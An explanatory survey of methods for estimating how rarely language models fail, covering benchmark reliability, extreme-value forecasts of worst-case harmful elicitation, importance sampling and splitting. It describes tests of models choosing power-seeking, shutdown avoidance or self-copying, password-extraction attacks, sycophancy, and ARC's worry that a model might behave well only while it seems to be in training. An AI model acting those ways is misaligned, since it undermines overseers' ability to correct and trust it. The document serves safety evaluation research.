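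Once a model is in use, AI developers can collect trials much faster than car makers can, but before release they have to pay for every response and its grading. Some methods reduce the number of samples developers need, and others use the worst cases in a small test to estimate the worst cases in a larger set of queries.

### Differences hidden by near-perfect scores

Engineers often describe reliability by the number of nines. A system with three nines works 99.9% of the time and fails 1,000 times in a million uses, while one with five nines works 99.999% of the time and fails 10 times. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the first system would get a perfect score 90% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. Most single runs would therefore show no difference between them.

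Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, 2026) measured such differences on school mathematics problems. They wrote nine problem templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Each model answered each question several times, and failed if its most common answer was wrong or there was a tie. The table shows the failure rates on three templates, with 16 answers per question.

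| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish with remoras attached | 0.0614% | 0.0254% | 0.0328% |
| Fog covering a city | 0.0216% | none observed | none observed |
| Coloured juggling balls | 0.114% | 0.0517% | none observed |

On the fish problem, all three models were over 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as GPT-OSS. On a test of 1,000 such questions, Qwen would get a perfect score 54% of the time and GPT-OSS 78%. An evaluator sampling questions at random would need about 41,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

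The gap between Qwen and Gemini on the juggling problem was larger. When Kim and colleagues observed no failures, they put an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, at 99% confidence. They based this on a million draws from stored answers to about 100,000 questions, but drawing the same answers again adds little information. Applying the rule of three to 100,000 questions gives a safer limit of about 0.003%. With that limit, Qwen's failure rate was still at least 38 times Gemini's, although a test of 1,000 questions would typically show scores of about 99.9% and 100%.

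When accuracy is near 100%, a tiny difference in score can mean a large relative difference in failure rate. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in ten failures. The ranking of models can also depend on the problem. GPT-OSS failed less often than Gemini on the fish problem but more often on the juggling problem.

The failure rate also depends on how a developer runs the model. Taking the most common of 4 Qwen answers instead of 16 raised the failure rate on the fog problem about eightfold, to 0.179%. A rate measured with one setting is therefore a poor estimate for a product that uses another.

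The failures were also concentrated on a few inputs. About 82% of GPT-OSS's failures on the juggling problem involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values for the share of balls of a given colour. The failure rate on questions with that value was therefore about 25 times the average. A benchmark with a single juggling question would probably use a different fraction and miss the weakness, while a user whose work often involved sevenths could encounter it repeatedly.

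## Can the worst cases in deployment be forecast from a small test?

The limits in the previous section treat every clean query alike. But a model that answers two queries harmlessly may have had a one in a thousand chance of a harmful answer on the first and a one in a trillion chance on the second. A tester who measures these chances can see how close the model came to misbehaving and how the highest chance changes as the test grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can be used to extend that trend to much larger sets of queries.

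### The statistics of maxima

Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records. The theory starts from the survival function S(x), the share of draws that are larger than x. The highest of n independent draws is no larger than x with probability [1 − S(x)]^n, or roughly e^(−n·S(x)). This probability is close to 0 when S(x) is much larger than 1/n, and close to 1 when S(x) is much smaller. The maximum therefore usually lies near the value that one draw in n exceeds, and the distribution below the upper tail has little effect on it.

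The table shows this one-in-n value for four distributions.

| Distribution | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, S(x) = e^(−x) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 4.75 |
| Power law, S(x) = 1/x² | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in n adds a constant 2.3 to the maximum. With a normal distribution, the amount added slowly shrinks. With this power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the maximum by 3.2. With the uniform distribution, the maximum can only approach a fixed upper limit.

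The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the highest of n draws, after suitable shifting and rescaling. If its distribution converges as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family, the uniform distribution to the Weibull family, and exponential and normal tails to the Gumbel family. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* (AidanGoth, 2023) compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many draws tend to follow a bell curve.

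A related theorem shows that values above a high threshold tend to follow a simple family of curves, so a forecaster can fit the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution. This is often safer than fitting one curve to the whole distribution. In AidanGoth's example, human height follows a normal distribution only up to two or three standard deviations from the mean. Extending that curve to the whole world population would underestimate how tall the tallest people are and how short the shortest are.

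### From ten queries to a forecast

Jones and colleagues applied this theory to language models. They measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test and convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%.

Jones and colleagues chose the score by analogy with the power laws that relate loss to training compute. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst one is a crude kind of optimisation, and −log p is the model's loss on the harmful answer. They therefore thought that the lowest loss among the queries might also follow a power law in the number of queries, though they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

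If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival function is close to a straight line in the upper tail:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The i-th highest of m scores counts, by a common convention, as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceeds.

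To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that one query in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n in the equation gives −log n = aQ + b, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast probability is then e^(−e^(−Q)). In terms of the loss on the harmful answer, this means

−log p = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log p falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose the worst query has p = 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and p = 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one third. If it keeps dropping by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 among 10,000 queries and 1.78 among 100,000.

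| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 45% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing harmful. But the forecast is that a deployment of a billion queries would include a query that elicits the harmful behaviour almost half the time.

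The same line also gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a set threshold. In this example, a and b are about −5.7 and −19.5, so one query in 2.6 million would be above 10%, and one in 2.4 billion would be above 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces a harmful output. If the line held for every query, this risk would be about 10% for 100,000 queries answered once each, although the worst query alone would have only a 1.7% chance.

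### Forecasts of dangerous answers

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model that had not learned to refuse such requests wrote 100,000 queries to draw out the answer. The researchers removed queries that already contained the answer's key word. For each remaining query, they calculated the probability that the model under test would reply with one particular sentence, which they could do without sampling any replies. They could then treat 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, and check each forecast against the true maximum.

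They compared the straight-line method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the scores of all the test queries instead of only the highest ones. The table shows average log errors, including those for a second experiment on misaligned choices.

| Forecast | Straight line through ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
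| Dangerous answers: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous answers: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the worst query, a log error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. The straight line's error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's hardly improved. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time. The straight line was too low in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%.

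Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk, giving an extrapolation from 900 to 90,000 queries as an example. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.3, the other 14% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average alone would then not show that most forecasts were fairly good and a few were extremely bad.

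To forecast behaviour frequency, the researchers switched from the probability of a whole sentence to that of its key word, because whole sentences rarely reach high probabilities. They used thresholds from 10% to 90% and only made forecasts when fewer than one in m queries exceeded the threshold, where m is the size of the test. The straight-line forecast was off by a factor of about 6 and the baseline by a factor of about 4,500. The baseline did much worse here than on worst-query risk because a small underestimate of an extreme probability leads to a large underestimate of how many queries reach it.

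Averaging the logarithms of forecasts from many random test sets cut the straight line's error from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of the error in a single forecast came from which queries happened to be in the test. The baseline's error hardly changed, which suggests that its bell curve was the wrong shape. A developer with only one small test set can't use this averaging to reduce the error.

For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing from the 100,000 with replacement. This slightly understates the risk in the largest deployments, because no draw can be worse than the worst of the 100,000. With 1,000 test queries, the straight line's log error rose from 1.1 for a deployment of 10,000 queries to 1.4 for one of 500,000. They also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the harmful sentence.

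### Forecasts of misaligned choices

The second experiment tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. It used 41 questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one question about power, a government agency offers the model a choice between analysing data for existing policies and creating new ones. Creating new policies counts as power-seeking.

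The questions stayed the same while the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) varied. Claude wrote about 100,000 system prompts, varying in tone and level of detail, for assistants in 21 fields such as sales and medicine. Each system prompt counted as a query, and its elicitation probability was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned action. The forecasts therefore concerned the worst result among many possible products built on the same model.

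The average absolute error for the worst system prompt was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. These figures include easy cases, in which some test prompt had already made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. When no test prompt had done so, the error was 0.14 against 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. On scores that combined ten questions, neither method was clearly better at forecasting the worst prompt. For behaviour frequency, the straight line was still much more accurate.

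Jones and colleagues caution that the questions were artificial and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended tasks. Still, the experiment shows that the method is not limited to queries written to extract forbidden information.

They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget when searching for harmful queries. A tester could have a cheap model write many queries or a more expensive model write fewer, better ones. In 223 comparisons, the forecasts picked the model that found the worse query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

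### How much ten points can show

A straight line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, if the true one-in-1,000 value is known but the rise in score per tenfold increase in queries could be a third smaller or larger, the forecast for 100,000 queries ranges from 0.5% to 4.4%, with a central value of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues do not give such ranges for their forecasts, but they list uncertainty estimates as an improvement they would like to see.

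Jones and colleagues also noticed that their forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, increasingly so for larger deployments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces this bias to the convention for converting ranks into probabilities. The convention treats the top score of 1,000 as a one-in-1,001 event, but its expected position on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. For the tenth-highest score, the figures are one in 100 and one in 105. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. For a straight tail and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the average error is equivalent to forecasting for about 2.2 times the actual number of queries. A different ranking convention can remove this bias, but not the random error.

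Using more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may not lie on the same line. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to the length of chatbot replies, using more than about 80 scores changed the forecasts from too high to too low. When they applied it to how improbable each reply was under a language model, using 500 scores instead of 10 made the overestimate about six times larger.

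### When the tail is not straight

Some distributions in the Gumbel family, such as the normal distribution, have tails that curve, so a distribution in the family may not follow a straight line over the range that matters. For the normal distribution, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values (2.33 and 3.09) predicts 3.85 for one in 10,000, close to the true 3.72. For one in a billion, it predicts 7.67, but the true value is 6.00. A forecast can therefore be close one order of magnitude beyond the test and far off six orders beyond it.

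Forecasts are too high if the tail is thinner than exponential, as in this case, and too low if it is heavier. They can also be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test missed. Schwarzer and Niekum illustrate this with a model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts came from an automated search for attacks that worked on it. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these stronger attacks, and a line fitted only to the ordinary prompts gives no information about them. A deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

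Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, for eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

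These results are a reason for caution about small tests, but they don't show that the method always underestimates the worst cases in real traffic. The tests had fewer than half as many prompts as the smallest in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and the reported factors come from the least favourable deployment size for each model. In a separate analysis of a 600-million-parameter model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar measure for deployments ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Whether a forecast is too high or too low can therefore depend on which part of the tail the test reaches.

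The difference from the original results may be partly because Jones and colleagues used a single template to write the queries for each question. Real prompts cover many subjects and intentions, so a small sample of them is more likely to miss the kind that produces the worst case.

### Measuring harm instead of one sentence

The probability of a particular sentence takes little compute to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Jones and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers each when too few queries produced anything relevant, and measured the share of answers that contained the key word anywhere.

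The highest scores again often lay close to a straight line. The forecasts' average log error for the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above it in deployment. These results are the best evidence that the method works for more than exact sentences, though they cover deployments of at most 10,000 queries.

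The check still used a proxy, because a harmless answer can contain the key word. Among thousands of queries with 100 answers each, the query with the highest observed share often ranks first partly because of sampling error, so its true probability is probably lower. The "true" values in the comparison had the same flaw, so the comparison could not reveal this bias.

Angell and colleagues instead used a program to judge whether a whole answer was harmful. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Their experiment used 309 harmful requests, each reworded in 25 ways, for 7,725 queries in total. They randomly assigned 30% of these to the test and 70% to the deployment.

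Their forecast does not use a fitted line. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n

If 5 of 2,318 test queries exceed the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it is about 88%. Angell and colleagues found that such forecasts closely matched deployment results at several thresholds.

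This supports using estimated harm probabilities in forecasts, but the test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Each request had 25 versions, split at random between the two sets, so nearly all the deployment queries were new wordings of requests in the test set. The formula also cannot extrapolate beyond the test set. If no test query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries. Extrapolating further requires a fitted tail. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the method of Jones and colleagues, but they did not test the combination.

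Their data also show how much the wording of a query can matter. For one harmful request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Grok-3 wrote the rewordings and had been asked only for paraphrases, not attacks.

### Larger deployments and different users

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer-range forecasts would require millions to billions of queries. They argue that going further requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment covers six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested, and any curvature in the tail could cause a larger error over that range. Their results support forecasts for a pilot with tens of thousands of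 users much better than forecasts for a service that handles billions of requests.

They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, object that the resulting power law may reflect how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than the spread of a model's outputs. This is less of a problem for forecasting the worst query, because the variety of prompts is part of the risk. But the fitted line then describes a particular model and source of queries, and a developer cannot assume that it holds for another source.

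*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this dependence. Eshra and colleagues generated random prompts from the vocabularies of several language models and estimated how often other models responded with extremely long or repetitive text. The estimates differed substantially depending on which model's vocabulary supplied the prompts. They therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to judge how common the behaviour will be in deployment.

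Overall similarity between test and deployment queries is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes, because a few queries in a million barely affect those measures. When they drew the test queries in the password experiment only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment queries from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

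Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will represent future ones for many risks, so that developers can build tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. They concede that attackers may adjust their queries to the model's replies and that users may find new applications as models improve, but they tested neither case. They point out that the alternative of searching directly for the worst queries can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others that users will encounter. They also suggest continuing to update the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal and the fitted line to help estimate how much longer the deployment could continue at low risk.

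Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error, with safeguards against making the model riskier. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the method kept replies normal in 79 of 80 checks and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

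## How can a very rare output be measured without millions of samples?

Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution in which the rare output is common and then corrects for the difference. Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. In good conditions, either method can replace millions of samples with a few thousand, but both can also produce a precise-looking estimate that is far too low.

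An output can be rare because few inputs lead to it, or because an ordinary input leads to it only when the model samples an unlikely sequence of tokens. A tester can isolate the first cause by running the model at temperature 0, or the second by sampling many answers to one fixed query. In deployment, the two combine. If one query in 1,000 is dangerous, and each dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the harmful output will appear about once in 10 million responses. Most of the methods below estimate only one of these two probabilities.

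### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives output x to a certain query, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it is not. The elicitation probability P is the sum of p(x)·h(x) over all possible outputs. Now take another distribution, q, called the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by q(x):

P = Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from q. Each harmful output contributes its weight, p(x)/q(x), and each harmless one contributes zero. The tester therefore samples from q, adds up the weights of the harmful outputs and divides by the total number of samples. The same formula works for unusual inputs if p and q are distributions of inputs.

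For example, suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal gives it half the time. Each occurrence of the answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 100 samples from the proposal, the tester sees the answer about 50 times, so the weights add up to about 0.01 and the estimate is about 0.01/100 = 0.0001. The standard error is 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million samples to be as precise.

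When the event is rare because of how tokens are sampled, the proposal is usually a version of the model that produces the event more often. An answer's weight is then the product of its tokens' probability ratios (original model to proposal), so small differences compound. If the original model gives every token of a 50-token answer 1.1 times the proposal's probability, the answer's weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

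### When the proposal misses part of the event

Large weights can make the estimate unreliable because they belong to outputs the proposal rarely produces. For example, a model might have two possible harmful answers with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal might favour the less common one.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the original model | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
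| Probability under the proposal | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Weight | 0.00002 | 90 |

In 1,000 samples from the proposal, a tester will see answer A about 500 times and will almost certainly not see answer B. The estimate is then 0.00001, which is ten times too low, but the standard error calculated from the sample is only 3% of the estimate. Answer B has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, and a single occurrence would raise the estimate to 0.09, which is 900 times too high. These errors cancel out over many tests, so the method is statistically unbiased, but 999 testers out of 1,000 would report an estimate that looks precise but is ten times too low.

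Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two causes of error in a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = (P²/N)·[(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here N is the number of samples, r is the rate of the event under the proposal, and D measures how unevenly the proposal covers the different ways the event can happen. In the example, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 810,000. For plain sampling, the bracketed expression would be about 10,000, so this proposal has 81 times the variance of plain sampling. The sample does not show this higher variance, because D depends almost entirely on an answer that is missing from the sample. Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size, a standard check based on the observed weights, can also look acceptable in such cases.

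*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind of underestimate, using a small model that writes children's stories. Two estimators with proposals aimed at very toxic stories came within 8% of the true rate of such stories. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition to include milder toxicity and reused the samples, both estimates were about 60% too low.

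### Single tokens and unusual inputs

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on unusual inputs in 2024 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human interests. Their paper, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, says they did this work because some actions would be so catastrophic that even one in deployment would be unacceptable, and a model will handle far more inputs in deployment than in training. Events that are rare in training may also become common later, for example because attackers look for the inputs that cause them. In the worst case, a model might behave well only while it appears to be in training. ARC suggests testing for this with a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the model could meet in deployment.

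Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler, using models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. For each kind, they chose 256 target tokens and estimated how often a random input would make the target the model's most probable next token. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling has only a 0.07% chance of producing an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

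The importance sampling methods drew inputs that made the target token more likely. One method chose each input token independently and did better on the smaller models. Another accounted for combinations of tokens and did better on the larger models, perhaps because they depend more on those combinations.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation. They recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them and calculated how often that distribution would lead to the target token. This method can be used without finding an input that produces the token. The better version split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 inputs would give 100 million artificial cases. This works only if the two parts are independent.

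Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but ARC is more interested in extrapolation, because for some events it may be impossible to find an example. ARC compares this to SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input will produce it, which is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. ARC also hopes that developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe without ever finding an input that causes one.

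ARC acknowledges that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter. Harmful behaviour is more likely to involve long answers or a series of actions.

### Harmful answers to a fixed query

Angell and colleagues studied whole answers that are rare because of how tokens are randomly drawn. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models into complying. For each request, they took one answer at temperature 0 and sampled 10,000 more at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

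| Model | One answer, temperature 0 | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change the ranking of models. When Angell and colleagues took few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples it had given them to more.

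The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the judge, a small language model that scored each answer. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of its answers, if the false alarms were spread evenly. False alarms could have been more common on other models' answers.

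Angell and colleagues then drew up to 1,000 answers per request from a proposal and compared the weighted estimates with the rates among the 10,000 ordinary answers. Importance sampling matched plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The team also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed more for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

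These comparisons can't confirm estimates below 10⁻⁴. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, the 95% interval for its rate is 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers in the reference sample. Their estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the probability of one of Phi-4's harmful answers therefore has no independent check.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

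Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could calculate. In most of them, a chosen token had to appear somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". A language model gives every possible next token a probability, even if that token isn't sampled. They could therefore generate ordinary samples of text and add up the target token's probability at each step, stopping if it appeared. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability of the event. For the rarest events, the standard error was less than 1.5%. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, counting occurrences would have taken about 10¹¹ samples to reach a standard error of 10%.

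This shortcut is more efficient than importance sampling, but it only works for events defined by particular tokens. Yang and colleagues used it to check their general method, Iterative Unalignment, which trains a separate proposal for each event. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma model (2.6 billion). The table shows how many samples each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column compares total compute, including training the proposal.

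| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Gain in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| The same three in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order, within 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |

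For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain on GPT-2 Small was over 800-fold at every text length and accuracy target in the published results. For the last event in the table, however, plain sampling took about 60 times less computation, because training the proposal used far more than it saved. Events that could happen in several orders were harder to estimate, consistent with the variance formula, because the proposal has to cover every order.

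The method needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event, but it needs no earlier examples of the event. When the target is a single token, the token's own probability is an almost ideal signal. For an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command, since the event cannot happen without it. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless cases, and one that leaves out part of the event can lead to a confident underestimate.

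### Splitting

Splitting needs a score that shows how close each case comes to the event. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a random prompt makes a model write more than 20,000 tokens. In an invented example, the longest 10% of answers to 1,000 prompts exceed 900 tokens. The tester keeps those 100 prompts and produces 900 variations whose answers also exceed 900 tokens, using a procedure that preserves the relative probabilities of the prompts. Of these 1,000 answers, the longest 10% exceed 2,000 tokens. The tester repeats the process from there, and 10% of the next 1,000 answers exceed 20,000 tokens. The probability of such an answer is then

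0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

This takes about 2,800 answers, and plain sampling would also have found about three cases in that many. The advantage grows quickly as the output gets rarer. With six such levels, about 5,500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million, while 5,500 plain samples would have only a 0.5% chance of including a single case.

Multiplying the probabilities compounds their errors. If all the answers were independent, each factor would have a relative standard error of 9.5%, and the product of three would have one of about 16%. The real error is larger, because variations on the same prompt tend to give similar answers.

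Eshra and colleagues used this approach in RareTrap, which builds its prompts from random strings of 40 tokens. It needs only a model's responses, so they could apply it to closed models.

| Model and reasoning effort | Length levels, in tokens | Estimated probability | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 3,706 → 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 878 → 1,719 → 8,118 → 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
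| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 492 → 1,022 → 2,243 → 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |

The estimate for Claude at high effort, for example, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token limit, so the user would have received no text. These runs concern wasted computation rather than dangerous content, for which a graded score is harder to define.

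Liu and colleagues applied a related method, the weighted ensemble, to token sampling. It samples only from the original model but changes how many continuations it generates from each unfinished answer. Suppose a tester has 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them seem likely to turn toxic. The tester continues each of those two 25 times and keeps only 50 of the others. The 50 continuations share the pair's total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them turn out toxic and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the tester misjudges which answers are promising, but poor judgement makes it noisier.

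The story-writing test showed only a small reduction in the number of samples needed. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best setting had a gain of 2.2, meaning it was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. Grouping unfinished answers by their current toxicity score alone did worse than plain sampling, with a gain of 0.38, and random grouping had a gain of 0.18. Even in the best setting, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate.

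In the same test, the spread of the estimates from Angell and colleagues' method implies a gain of about 0.6, far below the savings they reported. The choice of proposal may partly explain such differences, because a proposal cannot save any samples unless it produces the event more often than the original model does. When Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the proposal produced disinformation in 2.3% of samples and the original model in 2.6%.

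Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied ARC's single-token problem again, applying splitting to activations instead of text. Their splitting score is the target token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, and the event occurs when this difference becomes positive. Because activations vary continuously, the method can approach the event in small steps, which is difficult with discrete words. However, it draws new activations from a fitted distribution, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the fit. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mainly on hexadecimal inputs, to a poor fit in the distribution's tail.

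### What the methods need and how researchers checked them

| Method | Source of rarity | What it needs | How researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, importance sampling | Unusual inputs | Model weights and the exact probability of each input | Single tokens, down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Draw of tokens | Model weights, log probabilities, a judge and earlier examples | Plain samples, down to 10⁻⁴ |
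| Yang and colleagues | Draw of tokens | Model weights, log probabilities and a signal of progress | Mostly single tokens, down to 10⁻⁹ |
| Eshra and colleagues | Mainly unusual inputs | Responses and a graded score | Plain samples, in four cases |
| Liu and colleagues | Draw of tokens | A graded score and, for the best results, activations | Plain samples, down to about 10⁻⁵ |
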